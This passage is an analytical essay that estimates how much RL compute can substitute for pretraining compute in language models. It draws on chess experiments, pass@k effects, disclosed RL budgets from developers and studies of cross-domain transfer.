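This calculation assumes the split is the best one, so that an extra FLOP adds as much in either stage. It also holds model size fixed and treats all compute outside RL as pretraining. Each k applies only near the budget where it was calculated, so scores don't have to follow a straight line over a wide range.

The assumptions are not quite right. Fine-tuning used about 300 million tokens, and this is a noticeable part of the smallest budgets, so the true k is somewhat lower there. The measured shares also come from the point at which each run first reached the frontier. A run with slightly less pretraining and more RL might have done better at the same budget, so 19 and 2.1 are best read as upper estimates.

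Scores also change very little near the best split, so its exact position is hard to determine. The upward trend is more reliable because the whole range of nearly optimal shares rises with compute.

The best RL share rises because pretraining has diminishing returns. In the team's fit, the pretraining loss can't fall below 0.412, however large the model or its training set. The 20-million-parameter model was trained on up to 53 billion tokens, or about 2,600 per parameter, compared with a common rule of thumb of 20. More tokens add very little at that point, so it makes sense to put extra compute into RL. On the fitted frontier, the model can grow too, so pretraining stays useful for longer and the best RL share rises more gradually.

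Part of the rise in RL's best share of compute along the fitted frontier also comes from the form of the law, which caps the gains from pretraining but not those from RL. If RL follows an S-curve, as in ScaleRL, its best share should eventually fall unless more pretraining raises the curve's ceiling.

The chess runs suggest that the ceiling on RL performance depends on pretraining. Only the 20-million-parameter models had scores that flattened enough to estimate a ceiling. Their ceilings ranged from 12% to 47% across ten amounts of pretraining, and a linear fit to pretraining loss explained 90% of the variation. Because these models were all the same size, this is cleaner evidence than the comparison between ScaleRL's two models.

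These shares are in FLOP. RL would take a much larger share of GPU-hours, as it did for Beam. For the 50-million-parameter model, 2,000 steps of RL took about 160 hours on H200 processors. Even if every attempt had reached the limit of 3,072 tokens, the processors would have run at only about 1% of their peak speed.

### One attempt or sixteen

RL raised pass@1 in all the runs. Pass@16 improved for the smallest model, quickly at first and then more slowly, but for the larger models it stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly as RL continued.

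More pretraining improved both measures. Increasing the 200-million-parameter model's pretraining from 4 billion to 40 billion tokens raised its pass@1 before RL from 29.5% to 35.9% and its pass@16 from 73.3% to 80.4%, according to the scores the team released in pavelslab-nyu's *Chess-SFT-Models*. If RL adds nothing to pass@16, then b is zero and no amount of RL can match that 7-point gain. The same training runs can therefore give a slope ratio of 3 or 4 for pass@1 and no finite ratio for pass@16.

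To find out why, Shen and colleagues tracked how RL changed the probability of each legal move in a 50-million-parameter model. On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already among the model's top three choices. On hard puzzles, it often brought a correct move with a probability below 5% into the top three. But it also often raised the probability of a wrong move that the model already preferred and left the correct one outside the top three.

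These changes affect the two measures very differently. The next table gives invented examples for puzzles that take a single move.

| Change during RL | Chance of the correct move | Change in pass@1 | Change in pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplifies a correct favorite | 30% to 80% | +50 points | +0.3 points |
| Brings up a rare correct move | 1% to 20% | +19 points | +82 points |
| Strengthens a wrong favorite | 5% to 0.5% | −4.5 points | −48 points |

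Reinforcing a correct favorite move greatly improves pass@1 but hardly affects pass@16, because the model would almost always have found the move within 16 attempts anyway. Reinforcing a wrong favorite lowers pass@1 slightly and pass@16 a lot. Pass@16 can therefore stay flat even while RL teaches the model moves it almost never played before.

The team also tested a simpler explanation, that RL just makes the model more confident in the moves it already preferred. A uniform increase in confidence accounted for only 17% of the change in move probabilities after 750 steps.

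Researchers still disagree about how far this pattern extends to language models. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) cites an earlier count in which 0–1% of the problems in two math benchmarks were solvable only by the RL-trained model, even with up to 1,024 attempts. But *AuXSpec* (2026) found a large gain when it trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications for programs. With 256 attempts, the model solved 85.7% of problems before RL and 96.3% after it.

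Some of the reported losses may be statistical noise or a result of how researchers ran the tests. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Yang (2026) retested nine public models at standard limits on answer length, checking for crossovers, in which the RL-trained model is ahead with few attempts and behind with many. Only one model met the test for a real crossover. It passed narrowly, and failed after a correction for testing nine models. A short limit also distorts the comparison, because models with less RL training tend to run out of tokens more often.

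With a limit of 32,000 tokens, Yang found real crossovers in two 1.5-billion-parameter models but no clear loss in two 7-billion-parameter models. The losses came from the 2–3% of problems on which RL had taught the model to repeat the same wrong answer, much as RL had strengthened wrong moves in chess. On average, RL improved the models' chances of solving hard problems.

Task difficulty probably explains part of the disagreement. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained 100-million-parameter models on synthetic arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations. RL on problems of that length raised pass@1 but not pass@128, which was already almost perfect. When they ran RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could occasionally solve, pass@128 improved on longer problems too.

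Fine-tuning before RL may matter as well. In *RL Excursions During Pre-Training*, RL applied directly to a pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on grade-school math. When the model had first been fine-tuned on solutions to the same questions, RL still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. The chess models were all fine-tuned before RL, which may have left less for RL to discover. But fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, since the *AuXSpec* model was fine-tuned too.

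The right measure for the exchange rate depends on how people use the model. Someone who needs a correct answer the first time should value RL more than someone who can generate many answers and check them automatically.

### Tests on language models

Shen and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a language model of about 1 billion parameters. They pretrained it on up to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text and saved 14 versions, the first after 10 billion tokens. They then gave each version the same fine-tuning and RL on math problems.

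The pattern was the same as in chess. Versions with lower pretraining loss scored higher after RL, and the RL slope rose almost linearly with the logarithm of pretraining tokens. This supports the form of the law but not the 20–28% share, because the test used only one model size and did not estimate the best split between pretraining and RL compute.

*EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 100 language models, mostly with 1 or 4 billion parameters, and found that both pretraining and RL eventually stop giving useful gains. Improvements from pretraining became small beyond about 80–160 tokens per parameter. During RL, accuracy stopped improving after 8 to 16 passes through 100,000 problems, and pass@16 began to fall after 4.

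The 1-billion-parameter models allow a rough comparison of pretraining and RL. After 80 billion tokens of general pretraining, RL raised accuracy on math problems from 12.1% to 18.0%. Pretraining on another 240 billion tokens raised the score after RL by 2.1 points, to 20.1%. RL therefore added nearly three times as many points as the extra pretraining, with around 1% as much compute if each pass through the 100,000 problems used one attempt of about 1,000 tokens per problem.

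As with o1, this favorable rate applies only to the first round of RL. RL added about 6 points in both cases, so the extra pretraining didn't make RL more effective here. This differs from the steeper slopes in chess, possibly because the 1-billion-parameter models had already gained most of what they could from pretraining.

Making the model larger helped once it had enough data. After 80 billion tokens of pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower than the smaller one, but after 160 billion tokens it scored 27.8% after RL, compared with 17.5% for the smaller model. A developer whose gains from pretraining and RL have both leveled off may need a larger model rather than a different split of compute between the two.

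*RL Excursions During Pre-Training* seems to support starting RL much earlier. RL raised a 1-billion-parameter model's pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18% after 4 billion tokens of pretraining, a fifth of the usual recommendation for a model that size. The result was fragile, though, and some runs that started RL after between 4 and 10 billion tokens did not improve.

The language-model result is consistent with the chess finding that RL gives limited returns after very little pretraining. The language-model study trained each version until it stopped improving, without fixing total compute, so it shows that early RL can work but doesn't establish that it is the best use of the next FLOP.

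On harder math problems, RL from early versions was less effective. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pretraining substantially increased the gain from RL, while increasing the model to 4 billion parameters raised its scores but not the gain. This fits the chess result that data affects the RL slope more than model size does. It also suggests that the exchange rate depends on the content of the pretraining data, which a FLOP count does not measure.

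Qi and colleagues found that a model taken from partway through a long pretraining run did worse than one whose run was planned to end at that point, a problem that could affect any study of this kind. On the easiest MATH problems, pass@16 after fine-tuning was 9.4% for a model taken at 40 billion tokens and 18.0% for one whose full run was 40 billion. The difference arises because training normally lowers the learning rate (the size of each update) toward the end of a run, and the model taken partway through misses this step.

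*RL Excursions During Pre-Training* used such interrupted models, so it may understate how well RL works after a short but complete pretraining run. Shen and colleagues largely avoided the problem in their math test by lowering the learning rate for each version before fine-tuning.

### How far the results extend

Beam's pretraining used about 50,000 times as much compute as the largest chess pretraining run. Extending the chess results that far would be risky even if language models behaved the same way.

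The law is less accurate at the top of its range. When Shen and colleagues left out each model size in turn, the typical error was 1.3–1.7 points for the three smaller sizes but 4.8 points for the largest. They treat 4.8 points as the minimum error to expect for still larger models. The larger models also had less RL. In the team's list of released runs (Pre2Post-Chess-RL's *Chess-RL-Models*), the 20-million-parameter models trained for up to 5,000 steps and the 680-million-parameter models for at most 2,000.

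A more basic problem is that the law is a straight line in the logarithm of RL compute, so its predicted score eventually exceeds 100%. For a perfect pretrained model, whose loss is at the floor of 0.412, the law predicts a score of about 68% after 10^20 FLOP of RL. If each tenfold increase in RL compute adds 8 points, the prediction reaches 100% at 10^24 FLOP. A steeper slope would reach 100% with less RL compute, and the formula makes the slope steeper as models and datasets grow. Shen and colleagues therefore restrict their search to compute levels close to those they measured.

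The trend in the best RL share has the same weakness. If the best model size grows with compute as the pretraining fit suggests, the rise from 20% to 28% takes a little under two orders of magnitude of compute. Extending the trend to 10^25 FLOP would put the best RL share near 50%, but no experiment in this study supports a forecast over five more orders of magnitude.

Pretraining gains may also run out unusually early in chess. In the fitted loss formula, training on ten times as many tokens removes about 79% of the excess loss caused by limited data, compared with about 48% in the usual formula for language. A language model should therefore keep benefiting from more text for longer. Its best RL share could rise more slowly than in chess, and its slope ratio could stay higher over the same range of compute.

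## What developers spend on each, and what their choices show

Developers of large models have to divide their budgets between pretraining and RL without a fitted law to guide them. RL's share of training compute has risen from about 1% in the first reasoning models to more than half of the GPU-hours in some models from late 2026. In the log-linear model, a share above half would be the right choice only if the slope ratio were below 1, far lower than Ord's 3 or the 2.6 to 4 from chess. But developers have other reasons to spend heavily on RL, which could explain such a share even if the slope ratio is 3.

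### Disclosed budgets

In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that every company was still spending little on RL, and that raising that spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. Epoch AI quoted his essay that May, alongside the few RL budgets it could find. Nvidia, for example, used 140,000 H100 GPU-hours to train Llama-Nemotron Ultra with RL. Epoch AI converts this to about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 0.4% of the pretraining compute of the Meta model that Nvidia started from.

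Epoch AI's figure for DeepSeek-R1, 6 × 10^23 FLOP or about 20% of pretraining, now looks too high. Lambert cites DeepSeek's own figures of 0.14 million GPU-hours for RL and 2.66 million for pretraining, a ratio of about 5%. DeepSeek's H800 processors do arithmetic about as fast as H100s. Even at full 16-bit speed, they would perform only 5 × 10^23 FLOP in 0.14 million hours, and RL runs far below full speed. Epoch AI's conversion for Nvidia, applied to R1, gives 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is also 5% of its pretraining. If o1's RL used the same fraction and produced a ninefold compute-equivalent gain, each RL FLOP replaced 160 pretraining FLOP.

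In July 2025, xAI's launch video for Grok 4 included a chart showing that RL compute had grown to roughly match pretraining compute. Ord, who reproduces the chart, thought in November that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point but were probably close.

Beam's RL used 2.2 times as many GPU-hours as its pretraining. (Lambert gives "more than 1.7 times" because he counts pretraining as a full four weeks.) The estimate from processor speeds put RL at only 24–36% of total FLOP, and the number of rollouts offers a rough check. Park's *Reflection AI, 활성 23B로 추론 연산을 줄인 501B 오픈 웨이트 모델 Beam* (2026), a Korean summary of the launch, gives a maximum rollout length of 256,000 tokens. At 8N operations per token, 100 million rollouts of that length would take 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, or 59% of the total. The 24–36% range corresponds to an average of 57,000 to 100,000 tokens per rollout.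 RL would match pretraining only if the average were about 180,000, so it probably used fewer FLOP, though this check leaves out discarded rollouts and the extra compute for attention in long ones.

Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November 2026, has the highest ratio. Its RL ran on 2,048 GPUs for nine days. The company said pretraining took under three days but didn't say how many GPUs it used. Lambert assumed roughly 1,500, which gives a ratio of about 4. With 3,000 GPUs, the ratio would be about 2.

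| Model | RL share of the two stages | Measured in |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra, 2025 | 0.4% | FLOP |
| First reasoning models, Ord's estimate | about 1% | Training cost |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | about 5% | GPU-hours |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | about 50% | xAI's chart |
| Beam, October 2026 | 69% | GPU-hours |
| Beam, October 2026 | 24–36% | FLOP, estimated |
| Inkling 2 Small, November 2026 | about 80% | GPU-hours, estimated |

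These models come from different companies, and a company that has done an unusual amount of RL has more reason to advertise it. Still, estimates for the largest developers show the same trend. Lambert reproduces a chart by the research firm SemiAnalysis of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined compute use. Pretraining falls from 67% of the total in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while post-training and RL rise from 5% to 55%. The later quarters are estimates.

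Company-wide figures are a poor guide to any one model's budget because they can include experiments, failed runs and several models built on the same pretraining. Experiments can be a large part of the total. *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) reports that Reflection AI ran about 1.3 billion sandboxes (the isolated environments in which the model practices), including those used for evaluations and experiments. The main RL run produced a little over 100 million rollouts. One rollout can use more than one sandbox, but much of the sandbox use was probably outside the main run.

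### Why tenfold increases stopped being cheap

RL compute could grow so quickly because so little was used at first. In Ord's example, the first reasoning models took 1.01 times as much compute to train as their base models. Using ten times as much RL raises that to 1.1 times, which increases the total by about 9%. Another tenfold increase brings RL level with pretraining and multiplies the total by 1.8. The next multiplies it by 5.5, and each one after that multiplies it by nearly ten.

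In the log-linear model, each tenfold increase in spending adds the same number of points. Going from $0.1 million to $1 million, the figures Amodei gives, takes another $0.9 million, while going from $100 million to $1 billion takes another $900 million. At $2 per GPU-hour, Beam's RL would have cost about $14 million. Epoch AI assumed that price for DeepSeek's chips, which are older than Beam's, so the actual cost was probably higher.

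Epoch AI used similar reasoning in May 2025 to forecast a slowdown. OpenAI had increased RL compute tenfold between o1 and o3, which it released four months apart. At that pace, RL compute would match that of the largest training runs within about a year, and would then grow only as fast as total training compute, about 4x per year. Its growth would fall from three orders of magnitude per year to 0.6, so if the slope stayed the same, RL compute would add only a fifth as many points per year.

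A developer can delay this by moving compute from pretraining to RL, but not for long, because raising RL's share of a fixed budget from 50% to 90% multiplies RL compute by only 1.8.

Ord's prediction was more pessimistic because his slope ratio is 3. He calculated that getting the equivalent of one GPT-sized jump from RL alone would take a million data centers the size of xAI's, which has 200,000 GPUs. The run would use five years of the world's electricity. These numbers depend heavily on k. If RL and pretraining start with equal compute, the jump multiplies total training compute by about 500,000 if k is 3, 20,000 if k is 2.3, and 500 if k is 1.5. Even the 500-fold increase would take four to five years at 4x growth per year.

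### What a high RL share reveals

If developers have found the best split, their RL shares imply a slope ratio k, as the chess shares did. A 50% share implies a k of 1, and a 60% share implies 0.67. Beam's share implies a k of 0.45 when measured in GPU-hours and 1.8 to 3.2 when measured in FLOP.

The FLOP figures are close to the other estimates, and inefficient hardware use explains why RL's share of Beam's GPU-hours is higher than its share of FLOP. It doesn't explain why Reflection AI was willing to spend 69% of its GPU-hours on RL. Developers pay for GPU-hours, not FLOP, and if the inefficiency is constant, the best share of GPU-hours for RL is still 25% for k = 3. If efficiency gets worse as rollouts lengthen, the best share is even lower.

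The company may have spent more on RL than was best. If k is 1, a 69% share requires about 8% more total compute than the best split to reach the same score. The extra compute rises to 31% if k is 2 and 50% if k is 3. A developer would want to avoid a 50% excess, but detecting it requires experiments at several splits, and full-sized runs are too expensive to repeat many times.

The cost of serving the model is a better reason for developers to favor RL. More pretraining compute usually means a larger model, which costs more to run, while RL improves the model without making it larger. D is again lifetime inference compute in units of pretraining compute. If parameters and training text grow in equal proportion, 1% more pretraining compute adds about 0.5% to inference compute. The best ratio of RL to pretraining compute then rises from 1/k to (1 + D/2)/k. With k = 3, the best RL share of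 training compute is 25% if inference is negligible, 33% if D is 1, and 50% if D is 4. Reaching Beam's 69% requires a D of about 11.

That calculation assumes that RL doesn't change the length of answers. In the first reasoning models, RL made answers much longer, which would cancel some or all of the savings. Reflection AI used RL partly to shorten answers. Its chief technology officer, Ioannis Antonoglou, told Marshall that a model trained with a naive penalty on tokens "will just learn to not solve the task". He said that a very large amount of RL let Beam learn to solve tasks and stay brief. Some of Beam's RL compute therefore went toward shorter answers, a benefit that wouldn't show up in a comparison of scores alone.

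Developers may also be running short of good text for pretraining. Beam's 23.8 trillion training tokens came from only 13.7 trillion unique ones, and Reflection AI used its code about 2.3 times and its science and technical text 2.1 times on average. But it did not use all of its multilingual web text even once, so it was short of the most useful text. A model generally learns less from repeated text than from new text. If repetition halved the gain from a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, k would fall from 3 to 1.5 and the best RL share would rise from 25% to 40%. The lower k would be a real exchange rate at that budget, but it would result from a shortage of text rather than an improvement in RL.

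A developer that already has a finished base model can add RL without repeating pretraining, while more pretraining often means starting a new run and then repeating the RL. Suppose pretraining used 1 unit of compute, RL used 0.5, and k is 3. Doubling the RL takes another 0.5 units. Increasing pretraining by 26% has the same effect and would take 0.26 units if the old run could continue, but a new run plus its RL takes 1.76.

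OpenAI may have been in this position for some time. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, the company used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so 18 months of improvement came from post-training and RL. (Ho and Berg thought o3 might have been based on GPT-4.1 instead.) SemiAnalysis adds that OpenAI has since fixed its pretraining problems. If OpenAI relied on RL because of those problems, the choice is weak evidence of how RL and pretraining compare when both work.

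### Skills that only RL can teach

Pretraining on existing text may never teach some skills well, such as working through a long task with unfamiliar tools. A commenter in the online discussion of Ord's essay suggested that for skills that either stage can improve, the best share of compute to spend on RL might be only 5% at 10^28 FLOP, but developers might still spend 70% because the skills that only RL can teach matter more.

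This is consistent if those other skills are valuable enough. With logarithmic returns, the best budget for each use is proportional to the value of a tenfold increase in it. A 5% share for RL on the shared skills implies a slope ratio of 19, so a developer that raised RL's total share to 70% would spend 30% of compute on pretraining, 1.6% on RL for the shared skills and 68.4% on RL for the others. That split is best only if a tenfold increase in RL on the other skills is worth 2.3 times as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining.

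The next table repeats the calculation with a slope ratio of 3 for the shared skills. The last column shows how much a tenfold increase in RL on the other skills must be worth, relative to a tenfold increase in pretraining, for each RL share to be the best choice.

| RL share | k if all skills are shared | Required value of RL on other skills, if k is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.7 |
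| 60% | 0.67 | 1.2 |
| 70% | 0.43 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 0.25 | 3.7 |

A 50% share is therefore easy to reconcile with Ord's slope ratio, because the developer only has to value RL on other skills two thirds as much as pretraining. An 80% share is harder to explain this way alone, but the cost of serving and the shortage of text both reduce the value required. The explanation also depends on the skills being separate. If RL on the other skills also improves the shared ones, RL's return on shared skills is higher than it looks and k is lower.

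With logarithmic returns, the best split between RL and pretraining compute stays the same as budgets grow, even if the two improve a model at different rates, because doubling both halves the value of another FLOP of each. The same commenter argued instead that different rates must shift the best split toward spending almost everything on one of them.

With other formulas, the best RL share can change as total compute grows. Suppose a model's total error is the sum of two parts, one proportional to pretraining compute to the power −0.3 and the other to RL compute to the power −0.1. The RL part falls more slowly, so it makes up a growing share of the total error, and RL's share of the best budget grows too. A 1,000-fold increase in pretraining compute goes with a 3,500-fold increase in RL compute, so an RL share that starts at 10% rises only to 28%. In the chess experiment, the best RL share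 also rose with total compute.

The commenter's floor of 10–30% for each stage also prevents an extreme split. But a developer's budget that follows this rule doesn't show how much compute in one stage would replace compute in the other, because the rule is based on models learning something from each stage that they can't learn from the other.

### How the forecasts have held up

The forecasts about cost have largely proved correct. Epoch AI expected RL to reach the scale of the largest training runs within about a year, and two months later xAI's chart showed RL matching pretraining. Ord wrote in November 2025 that scaling RL by another 10 or 100 times might bring one or two more jumps in reasoning beyond GPT-5, but that RL scaling would no longer be cheap after that. A year later, RL used more GPU-hours than pretraining in both Beam and Inkling 2 Small. At that level, a tenfold increase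 in RL multiplies the total cost of training several times.

Models have kept improving rapidly since the end of cheap RL scaling. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

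Developers also continue to report gains from RL itself. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes an RL recipe that "sustains long, log-linear performance improvement", and Reflection AI saw no sign of a plateau as it increased Beam's RL compute. These results count against Ord's suggestion that RL was nearing its effective limit, but not against his slope, because his model predicts steady gains for each tenfold increase in compute. He argued only that the increases would become unaffordable.

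Ord also expected most further gains from RL to depend on longer reasoning. Beam's results are mixed on this, since RL both raised its scores at a given answer length and improved its ability to use longer answers. If RL lets a model do the same work with fewer tokens, a developer can use the savings to lower the price or raise the score.

Even a score that rises during a single run can give a misleading slope. With its largest reasoning budget, Beam scored 35% on DeepSWE when 79% of the RL run was complete and 41% at the end. If compute was spread evenly over the run, Beam gained six points from 27% more RL compute. That is almost 60 points per tenfold increase, about three and a half times the slope of OpenAI's o1 plot. But Reflection AI added harder software-engineering tasks at the 83% mark, so some of the gain probably came from better training tasks. A slope this steep also couldn't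 continue for long on any benchmark, since two tenfold increases would take a model from 0% past 100%.

The same problem applies to progress across the whole industry, where even more things change at once. Suppose a new model scores 20 points higher than its predecessor, with the same pretraining and 100 times as much RL compute. If a tenfold increase in pretraining is worth 15 points and RL caused the whole improvement, RL's slope is 10 points per tenfold increase and k is 1.5. If better tasks, better algorithms and longer answers caused half the improvement, RL's slope is 5 points and k is 3. The same 20-point gain fits both values of k, and the 15 points for pretraining is also an assumption.

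The 18 months in which OpenAI reportedly kept the same base model come closest to isolating the effect of RL, but OpenAI also changed its training data, tools and use of inference in that period. METR's doubling time reflects all of these as well as improvements in pretraining, so it would fit a slope ratio of 3 with rapidly improving methods just as well as a slope ratio of 1.5 with methods that improve more slowly.

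## How narrow transfer changes the accounting

Most of these exchange rates come from tests that closely resemble the RL tasks. For example, ScaleRL took its validation and training problems from the same collection, and the chess models were trained and tested on chess puzzles. Pretraining on general text improves many abilities at once, so a rate measured only in the RL training domain overstates how much RL improves general ability. The overstatement is large if a developer trains in only one domain. It mostly disappears if the developer can build RL tasks for every domain that matters, but then the cost of RL must include the cost of building those tasks.

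### An example with ten domains

Suppose general ability is the average score in ten equally weighted domains, and pretraining raises all ten at the same rate. The developer runs RL in one domain, where k is 3 as in Ord's estimate, and a fifth of the gain carries over to each of the other nine. If RL adds 10 points in the trained domain, it adds 2 in each of the others, so the average rises by 2.8 points, or 28% of the in-domain gain. This raises k from 3 to 3/0.28, or about 10.7, and lowers the best RL share from 25% to about 9%. Matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining with RL in a single domain would take more than 10^21 times as much RL compute, which is impossible in practice.

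More generally, let w be the trained domains' share of the total weight, and let t be the fraction of the in-domain gain that carries over to the other domains. The average gain is then w + t(1 − w) times the in-domain gain, and k is 3 divided by that factor.

| Weight of the trained domains | k if nothing carries over | k if a fifth carries over | k if half carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 10.7 | 5.5 |
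| 30% | 10 | 6.8 | 4.6 |
| 50% | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 80% | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| 100% | 3 | 3 | 3 |

### How much carries over

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, ran RL on Qwen3-4B-Base with 5,000 problems from one domain at a time and tested each resulting model on mathematics, science, logic and puzzles. Math RL raised scores in the other three domains by an average of 7.3 points, or 28% of its gain in mathematics. Training directly on each of those domains raised scores by 27 points in science, 77 in logic and 27 in puzzles. On average, math RL produced about 20% of the gain from in-domain RL, so the one-fifth in the example is realistic for this experiment.

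Transfer into mathematics was much stronger. RL on logic problems raised the math score by 24.2 points, almost as much as the 25.7 from math RL. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, found a similar asymmetry when they trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on Guru, their collection of RL tasks in six domains. Mathematics, code and science improved even when RL used tasks from another domain, while logic, reading tables and simulation (predicting what a program does without running it) improved mostly when RL used tasks from the same domain. Both teams suspect that pretraining had already covered the subjects that improved easily, so almost any RL could bring those abilities out.

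Mathematics may also be an unusually poor source of transfer. In *Transferability for General Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used RL to train small models on 1,000 problems from one domain at a time. Training on tables raised simulation scores by 14.6 points, while training on mathematics raised them by only 5.0.

RL in one domain can even make a model worse elsewhere. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu et al., 2025) compared 18 public RL-trained models with the models they started from. On average, scores rose 2.9 points inside the trained domains and fell 3.2 points outside them. Individual results varied widely. One model gained about 25 points both inside and outside its domain, while another gained 30 inside and lost 23 outside. In the team's own controlled runs, math RL helped with code but not with law, finance or medicine.

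In *RL Excursions During Pre-Training*, math RL left a 1-billion-parameter model's scores on six general benchmarks essentially unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning on math solutions lowered them by 4 to 8 points. RL therefore seems safer than fine-tuning for a model's other abilities, but unchanged scores still count as zero transfer, which makes k equal to 30 in the ten-domain example.

The best evidence for broad transfer comes from Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?* They also trained Qwen3-4B-Base with RL on 5,000 math problems. The model's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, rose from 58.5% to 82.9%, a gain three times as large as the one on MATH500, a set of competition math problems. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended conversation, its win rate against an older GPT-4 rose from 26.5% to 64.2%. RL on chat prompts, using a reward model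 that predicts human preferences, improved math scores nearly as much as RL on math problems did.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, also found substantial transfer when they ran math RL on a 14-billion-parameter model. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, found gains on puzzles and losses in code. The next table compares the results of math RL in points.

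| Study | Starting model | Gain in mathematics | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | +8.2 | code +20.7, conversation +37.7, science 0 |
| Huan and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base | +26.2 | other reasoning +20.8, non-reasoning tasks +7.6 |
| Yang, Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | +25.7 | science +9.0, logic +9.0, puzzles +3.8 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | +19.6 | puzzles +15.0, code −6.9 |
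| Hu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | +6.5 | other domains +1.4 |
| Hu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | +3.1 | other domains −1.8 |

The starting model probably explains part of the disagreement. The largest transfers came from base models, which had not yet learned to work through a question and give a complete answer. A model can learn that from RL in almost any domain. The two models in the last rows had already learned it, one from instruction tuning and the other from imitating DeepSeek-R1, so what they had left to learn from RL was more specific to mathematics. This can't be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues also started from a base model and its code scores fell.

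Some of the gains may also reflect better-formatted answers rather than better reasoning. Yang, Wang and colleagues measured Qwen3-4B-Base at 40.6% on MATH500 at the start of training, whereas Yin and colleagues measured the same model at 71.6%. A gain of 25.7 points from the lower score may come largely from learning to answer in the format the test expects. Yin and colleagues checked for this on MATH500 and found that formatting errors accounted for less than two points of the base model's failures.

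### Whether transfer keeps growing

All these numbers come from comparing a model before and after one round of RL, but k depends on what further RL adds. The ten-domain example assumes that a fixed fraction of the *gain* carries over, which makes the slope shallower outside the trained domain. Suppose instead that a fixed fraction of the *compute* carries over, so that each FLOP of math RL counts as a fifth of a FLOP of science RL. The science score then follows b·log10(R/5), where R is RL compute and b is the in-domain slope. It stays 0.7b points below what the same amount of science RL would give, but improves at the same rate, so k stays at 3 even with RL in one domain. A single before-and-after comparison can't distinguish these cases.

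The evidence on longer training favors a shallower slope outside mathematics. Hu and colleagues tested their math model during training and found that the gap between its in-domain and out-of-domain gains widened, then stabilized once training began to repeat problems. If RL compute simply counted for less outside mathematics, the gap would have stayed constant.

Yin and colleagues provide a looser comparison. Their version trained on 5,000 general questions scored 65.9% on Arena-Hard, while General-Reasoner-4B, which another team trained from the same base model with 46 times as many questions, scored 65.0%. General-Reasoner-4B did better on some harder tests, such as the science questions of GPQA Diamond, where it scored 50.0% against 38.9%. The two teams used different recipes, but RL on questions with checkable answers seems to have soon stopped improving conversation, even as it continued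 to improve science. If broad transfer mostly comes from the first round of RL, estimates based on the before-and-after numbers overstate how much later rounds will transfer and understate k for general ability.

Skills learned through RL can also fail to transfer within a single kind of task. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to work out which inputs would make a short program produce a given output. It reached about 90% accuracy on new programs of the kind it had trained on, but accuracy fell to 6% when the input and output could differ in length. The model had learned to work backward step by step, but on the harder versions it often went back to guessing whole answers, usually until it ran out of tokens.

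Adding an equal number of problems with only one correct answer restored much of the lost accuracy, even though the harder tests required several answers. The added problems were not clearly harder than the originals, so a developer may be able to broaden a skill with little extra compute by choosing the right variety of tasks. But this result also means that the choice of ten domains is arbitrary, and that a score in "mathematics" or "code" may not show narrow transfer within the subject.

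### Training in every domain

A developer who wants general ability can train on every domain instead of relying on transfer. Suppose tasks exist for all ten domains and the developer divides RL compute equally among them. If we ignore transfer, the score in each domain follows b·log10(R/10), which equals b·log10(R) − b. Splitting the compute lowers the score in every domain by b points, the same as if RL needed ten times as much compute to reach a given score. The slope is unchanged, so k is 3 again.

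Splitting RL compute across domains is also better than concentrating it in one, unless the total is very small. If a fifth of the gain carries over to other domains, RL in one of the ten raises the average by 0.28b points for each tenfold increase in compute. RL in all ten raises it by b points per tenfold increase, but needs ten times as much compute before scores start to rise. The two approaches give the same average at about 25 times the compute at which RL in a single domain first becomes useful. Transfer between the trained domains would lower that threshold.

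Experiments with mixed training support this calculation. Cheng, Hao and colleagues compared RL on 3,000 problems from one domain with RL on a mixture of 18,000 problems from all six. The mixture generally matched or beat the single-domain version in each domain, so training on six times as many problems produced one model with roughly the combined skills of six specialists. Yang, Liu and colleagues found that training on an even mixture of 6,000 problems beat training on 1,000 from any single domain, in every domain they tested.

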